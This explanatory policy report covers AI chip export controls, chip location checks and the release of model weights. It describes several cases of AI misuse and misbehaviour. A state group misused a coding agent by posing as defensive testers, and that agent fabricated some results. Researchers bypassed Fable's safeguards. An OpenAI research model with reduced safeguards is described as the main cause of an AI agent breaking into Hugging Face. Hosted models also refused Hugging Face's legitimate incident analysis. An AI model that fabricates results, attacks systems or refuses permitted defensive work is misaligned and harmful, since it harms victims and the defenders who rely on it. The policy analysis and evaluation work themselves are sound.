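The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the licensing records on 19 November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, about one in four, for export between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

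Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent are all now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which does not by itself forbid exports to them. Their 272,000 chips make up 31 percent of the total. The Pentagon had listed Tencent by January 2025, before these approvals, but not the other three. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some recipients were added only after Commerce had approved their licences. It does not name them, but Tencent cannot be one of them. Officials may therefore have approved as many as 122,000 of the 272,000 chips before the Pentagon listed the buyer.

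EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Chris McGuire, a former US official, nevertheless spoke of listed companies receiving over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. Writers made the same mistake of treating approval as delivery when they discussed the undelivered trucks for Iraq.

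Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200s and related chips in China. If each sold for about $30,000, that would be some 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved, though other quarters may have added more. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorised imports.

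The records give better evidence about how carefully officials reviewed the sales. Nvidia pointed out that the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions, and Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought that approving one chip in four did not look indiscriminate. But applicants can ask for more than they expect to get, so a low approval rate is weak evidence of scrutiny. According to the committee, every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found that their offices were empty. Mast left open whether Commerce had approved sales through the two firms, but the "low" rating was clearly not based on a visit to their offices.

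### Smuggling and renting

Chinese buyers also obtained chips without licences. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

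A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country's data centre. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but a company that rented chips did not have to buy them.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, if the exporter knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion, except for sales to American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

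The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Johnson reported that companies with pending or continuing chip sales had 90 days to obtain the new licences. But the official text gives that period, which ends on 17 February 2027, only to data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies.

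A "large amount" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or at several linked ones. About 760 H200s reach that threshold, and they would need nearly four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model described above. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct large training runs. It is less of an obstacle to running models, because a company could serve its users from many small, unlinked centres.

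The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. These can run on the same chips as other AI, so an inspector would have to examine what the customer was computing, not just count the hardware.

Enforcement will depend on whether data centres know who their customers are, and shell companies can hide that from a business renting out chips as easily as from one selling them. The division of work within the government may also be a difficulty. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

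### Downgraded chips and location checks

Nvidia's chips for China show how hard it is to weaken a product in the right way. The H800's data link ran at less than half the speed of the H100's, but the chip was about as fast at most of the arithmetic used in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that the chips exchanged less data. V3 performed about as well as some leading American models. For the H20, Nvidia drastically cut the speed of arithmetic but gave the chip faster memory than the H100, which made it poor for training and good for running models.

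A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, though this takes more electricity and more complicated engineering. A limit on each chip therefore works only together with a limit on the total. Export encryption was different, since a customer with a thousand copies of a 40-bit product still had 40-bit protection. One advantage of weakened chips over weakened encryption is that Americans need not use them and so do not share the flaw.

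Location checks are meant to reveal smuggling. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. From southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, the exchange would take at least 20 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, because congested networks also cause delays. A chip that is kept offline does not reply at all, but the seller could reasonably ask the customer why it had stopped answering.

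A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require location checks on exported chips, and by that December Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers. Similar checks would have revealed the loss of many of the missing Stingers, which the CIA could not trace. They would not detect remote use of a rented chip, because the chip stays where the exporter said it would be. Like other end-use monitoring, they also cannot undo a loss they detect.

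A switch that let the supplier disable chips remotely would do more, but the history of GPS suggests that foreign customers would resent it even if nobody ever used it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that any existed and argued publicly against building them, partly because hackers might take control of them. The attack on Juniper supports that argument against a remote off switch. The argument is weaker against a location check, because an intruder who defeated one could hide where a chip is but could not turn off a hospital's computers.

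### Applying the record to China

China is itself the rival, as the Soviet Union was when it bought British jet engines. Its AI developers are highly skilled and could use H200 chips immediately.

The main difference from the engines is that China could not easily copy the chip. To copy the Nene engine, Soviet engineers mainly needed a suitable alloy. Chinese engineers with an H200 would lack the machines to manufacture it at the same quality and price, and they would not get those machines by taking the chip apart. The sale mostly transfers hardware, while the know-how for making it stays in the United States and Taiwan.

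China's dependence on American chips is harder to assess. A chip keeps working for years without its maker's help, so the United States could not shut down a Chinese data centre by cutting off support, the way it grounded much of Iran's F-14 fleet. It could withhold the next generation of chips, and Chinese programmers would find Nvidia's software hard to abandon. But a buyer can refuse this kind of dependence. China's fear of being cut off helped end the Peace Pearl fighter upgrade, and American policy on the H20 gave it new reason for that fear. If Moorhead is right that the Chinese government held back H200 imports, it was resisting the dependence that Lutnick hoped to create.

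Chinese substitutes exist but were scarce in 2025. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, most of them for Chinese customers. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has probably expanded since. Even so, the requests for 3.4 million American chips suggest that Chinese companies could not get what they wanted at home. This shortage supports the case for denial, because imports during a shortage add to China's total. The case for selling would be stronger if Chinese factories made more chips than their customers would buy.

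The 879,868 approved chips would equal more than four years of Huawei's production at Kessler's figure for 2025. Rising output would shorten that considerably, so full delivery might have saved China a year or two in accumulating computing power. Actual deliveries were probably much smaller. It is less certain how much such a head start would have improved Chinese models, because developers also improve them through better methods and data.

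### Applying it to the Gulf states

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is an American adversary, so the chips would help an adversary only if they were diverted or if either country's government or alignment changed.

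Diversion to China is the most likely of these. G42 once worked closely with Chinese companies, and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Stealing the hardware would be hard to hide, because the newest chips come in racks that weigh more than a tonne and stand in a few large buildings. Remote use is a greater danger, and the November 2026 rule applies to Gulf data centres too. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf monarchies.

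The Gulf states depend on their supplier more than China does. They have no comparable chip industry, American companies will operate some of the data centres, and they will want each new generation of chips. Huawei could offer an alternative, but it will have few chips to export as long as it cannot meet Chinese demand. A threat to stop deliveries should therefore influence the Gulf states for some years.

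Gulf states may also gain leverage over the United States. If American AI companies come to rely on Gulf electricity, money and data centres, Washington will find it harder to punish a violation, just as it struggled to punish Pakistan in the 1980s. The US government could reduce this risk by keeping enough capacity at home to do without any one host.

A revolution in a country that had bought AI chips would probably do less harm than Iran's did in 1979. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so a hostile government would inherit machines that would soon be outdated and hard to repair. However, officials might not see a revolution coming, just as they did not foresee the Shah's fall.

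### Where the comparison with older technology fails

A company that trains a model on H200s keeps the model after the chips wear out, and can copy it at almost no cost. Withholding parts weakened the F-14 fleet because the aircraft themselves were the weapon. Withholding later chips would slow development of the next model, but the company could keep using the models it had already trained.

A data-centre operator that rents out computing power can end a customer's access within minutes, whereas Britain could not recover the Nene engines it had exported. Renting computing power to China might therefore be safer than selling it chips, provided the operator knew the customer and could see enough of its work to recognise misuse. The November rule allows for this, because officials will consider licence applications case by case.

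The historical cases are also a poor guide to how much a delay matters. British engines saved the Soviet Union two years, which mattered because of the Korean War. Supporters of denying chips to rivals believe that a lead of a year or two in AI could be decisive even in peacetime, because a country could use advanced AI to develop its successors faster. None of the earlier technologies could improve itself in this way. If these supporters are right, the record understates the danger of selling chips, but it may overstate the danger if rivals can catch up quickly by copying published methods.

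## Access to frontier AI models and release of their weights

A company that cannot get enough chips to train an AI model can still use one that someone else trained. Developers share frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, either by hosting them or by publishing their weights. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some, ban a customer or withdraw the model. A model has open weights if anyone can download its learned parameters, run it and alter it.

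*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains why publishing weights is irreversible. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. They can also run copies on private computers, where nobody else sees their requests. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publication cannot take the model back.

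### Why developers publish weights

Open weights have advantages for users. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the hospital's copy.

Governments also see a competitive advantage in open models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports both open-weight models and exports of American AI to allies. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of the same year promotes international open-source communities and help for developing countries. Publishing weights can win users quickly, but it gives the supplier little hold over them, because a downloaded model needs nothing more from its developer. The research reactors of the 1950s, by contrast, needed fuel, which often came from their supplier.

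Limited computing capacity gives Chinese companies a further reason to publish their models' weights. Three days after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve those customers on their own chips. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights.

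NIST (2025), the American standards agency, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. An analyst argues in Just Security that Chinese models are displacing American open models even among American companies. This is the main competitive argument for the United States to publish more open models of its own.

### What adversaries have done with American models

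The best-known military use of an American open model is small in scale. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the military's leading research academy, had adapted a version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions and processing intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce it against people who already had the weights.

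The episode shows that an adversary's military can use published weights, but not that the military gained much from them. The researchers started with a fairly small model that was already out of date and added only about 100,000 military dialogues. Chinese companies were publishing comparable models by then. Meta was competing mainly with other American companies, so the case only loosely meets this report's test of rivalry.

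A more serious case involved a hosted model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed that November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group misused Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that can write and run software by itself, by falsely presenting the attacks as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. The agent also fabricated some results, so human operators had to check its work.

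Hosting the model allowed Anthropic to notice the campaign but did not prevent it. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no developer would have seen the requests. Misuse of open models is therefore harder to detect, so known cases probably overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models.

Rivals can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights, a practice called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Just Security analyst says Chinese developers have done this with American models. A provider can ban customers who appear to be copying its model, but a developer that spreads its questions over many accounts can look like many ordinary users.

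### How far open models lag behind

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24 percent. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2 percent. Those models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

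In the other test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, weakly protected organisations.

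The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal may find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

A later test suggests that open models are still improving. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Irregular used different scenarios, so its result does not show whether GLM-5.3 is better than Kimi K3.

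Evaluators also measure the gap in time. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But in April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed unusually large advances in hacking, and the institute warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would match them. CAISI (2026) estimated a longer gap in overall ability, with DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

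Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, though repetition would not help with a step the model could not do at all.

If these gaps persist, withholding an American model's weights delays adversaries' access to a comparable open model by months, not years. The delay may be longer for the hacking abilities that appeared in April.

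### The order on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order imposing a licence requirement that covered even foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

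The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the danger was small. But if its tests were right, the order did not deny adversaries anything they could have gained from this particular bypass. Officials may also have feared that someone would find a more serious one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports that the order did not give details of the concern.

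The order's legal basis was unusual. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters requiring licences for exports to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for a letter covering every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

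Allied governments reacted angrily. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not blame anyone for the shutdown but said that countries should build and diversify to avoid depending on a few American providers (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026).

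The shutdown also affected defenders. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) reports that before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including water and power companies, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

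The AI researcher Gary Marcus warned that the order would drive Chinese-born researchers at American companies back to China. One precedent is Qian Xuesen, who left the United States in 1955 after American officials accused him of communist sympathies, and who later headed China's missile academy.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from its order. It lifted the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

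The order lasted only 18 days, so its long-term effect is uncertain. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes to*, Kerry (2026) compares the reaction to European distrust of American technology after the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. He counts about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Many of these probably began before the order, so the total does not measure its effect. A better sign would be allied governments cancelling American contracts or moving important work to other models.

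Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one protection against another cut-off. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American order meant to keep technology from adversaries could lead allies to adopt an adversary's technology.

### Who withholding delays

Commey's mathematical model compares how long different groups would wait for an equivalent if a developer withheld an AI system. A group might build, steal or distill a substitute, or use a foreign release. In the model, each group finds a substitute at its own rate, λ, so its chance of having one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*) and its average wait is 1/λ. Publishing the weights gives everyone the capability at once, which adds the remaining e^(−λ*t*) to a group's chance of having it by time *t*.

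Commey's main example assumes, for illustration, a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence services, and 0.70 for defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. The table shows the results after one year if the model is equally useful to every group.

| Group | Average wait without release | Has a substitute after one year anyway | Added by release |
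|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Casual misusers | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries because a larger share of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. Withholding it may therefore delay the people who protect computers more than the spies who attack them, which challenges a common argument for secrecy.

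But it is not enough to justify release. Suppose a given amount of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. Release then produces a net gain of 11 percentage points. Casual misusers, who have few other ways to get such a model, gain nearly 100 points. If each of those points does even a ninth as much harm as a point gained by sophisticated adversaries, the net gain disappears. This calculation leaves out other benefits of release, such as privacy, and the harm from being unable to reverse it.

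The result also depends on how useful the model is for attack compared with defence. If it is more than about 28 percent more useful for attack, adversaries gain more than defenders after one year. In Commey's example, the model is about 16 percent more useful to adversaries, which narrows the gap, with defenders gaining 0.47 and adversaries 0.43.

The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but all of them may get one on the same day. Suppose a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model six months after an American one appears. An earlier American release would have given every group, including casual misusers, the capability six months sooner, but would have made no difference to whether they had it after a year. The lags measured by the British institute make this plausible, although a particular group may not be able to use a comparable model as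 soon as it is released.

Another assumption is that the chance of finding a substitute is the same every month. Rivals usually need time to catch up, so the chance is probably low at first and rises later. In that case, withholding a model would delay adversaries more reliably in the first few months than the formula implies.

The results can also reverse if defenders can easily buy hosted access. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at a rate of 0.2. Publishing the weights then adds, after a year, 82 percent of the capability for adversaries and 22 percent for defenders. Wide hosted access with good checks on customers could produce a situation like this.

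Commey also ranks four policies by their overall benefits and harms. Under the main assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for about 1.7 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately is a close second, followed by permanent hosting and then publishing with minimal safeguards. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44 percent and permanent hosting in 18 percent. Over a wider range of assumptions, the two were almost equal, at 33 and 32 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right.

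### How weights differ from earlier technologies

Published weights resemble published encryption software more than they resemble weapons or nuclear technology, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

| Technology | Copying | Skill needed to use it | Hardware needed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Almost free | Low for simple uses, higher for adapting the model | From one good computer to dozens of AI chips | Impossible |
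| Strong encryption | Almost free | Low when built into ordinary products | An ordinary computer or phone | Impossible |
| Portable missiles | Requires a factory | Some training | The missile and its launcher | Partial, through buybacks and ageing |
| Nuclear weapons know-how | Designs are easy to copy, practical skill is not | Very high | Large plants and scarce material | Impossible for knowledge, possible for some equipment and fuel |
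| Hosted AI model | Partial, through distillation | Low | An internet connection | Possible within hours |

Encryption protects its users directly, but an AI model that finds a software flaw helps defenders only after someone has written, tested and installed a fix. Attackers can use the same model to find flaws to exploit.

Hardware requirements restrict who can run some open models more than they restrict who can use encryption. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most casual misusers would therefore have to rent access from a company hosting the model, and that company could monitor them. But smaller models run on a single computer, and anyone can use a large model's answers to train a small one.

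A model also provides much of the skill that recipients of earlier technology needed time to learn. Chinese missile crews needed months of Soviet instruction, and Afghan fighters took a three-week course on the Stinger. A model can explain how to use it and correct a beginner's mistakes. It cannot supply everything, and the spies who used one had to check its results because it invented some of them.

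Nuclear technology is the most popular comparison in writing about AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics object that AI has many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, and digital systems are hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

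One proposal in the review, "Chips for Peace", is modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI and share its benefits, while restricting chips and other essential inputs for countries that stayed out. The comparison works fairly well for chips, which inspectors can count and suppliers can withhold, like nuclear fuel. It fails for published weights because copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors cannot measure a loss as they can with missing plutonium.

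### Staged release, early access for defenders and hosting

In a staged release, a developer shares a model in steps and checks for problems before each one. In 2019 OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 before publishing the largest version 264 days after announcing it. This method works only if the developer is willing to stop. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening hosted access to the model. During that time two governments reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented hacking attempts, but Moonshot still published on schedule.

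Giving defenders early access is more ambitious, because they must find and fix weaknesses before adversaries get an equivalent model. Commey assumes that selected defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. At the adversary rate of 0.95, a six-month head start then succeeds 60 percent of the time and a year's head start 70 percent. If adversaries instead need an average of five and a half months, the middle of the British institute's estimate for open models, a year's head start succeeds only 53 percent of the time. Faster repairs would help more than a longer head start, which would hardly help because most of the failures would come from adversaries finding a substitute first.

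It also matters which defenders get early access. Large technology companies can use it quickly, but a small hospital may depend on others to find and repair the flaws in its software. Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, was at first open only to American organisations, which Kerry says frustrated foreign diplomats. Excluding allies limits the risk of leaks but leaves their systems exposed.

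Hosted access gives the supplier the most control, but it can obstruct defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI later identified the main cause as one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Commercial hosted models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, on its own computers. Commey suggests that providers could create an emergency service for identified security teams and record its use for later review. This would meet some of the need for open weights without giving the same abilities to everyone.

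Hosting also works better if the supplier can distinguish between its customers. With reliable identity checks, Anthropic could have obeyed the June order without cutting off Americans, and Washington could have barred Chinese military users without barring Britain. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of continued access, which might reassure allies more than a promise that Washington will not issue such an order again.

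A supplier that wants to eventually publish a model's weights takes the least risk by waiting until an equally capable open model is available. By then, its release adds little to what adversaries or casual misusers can do. But the release will attract fewer users, because many will already have adopted the other model. A supplier trying to win a rivalry therefore has a reason to publish sooner.
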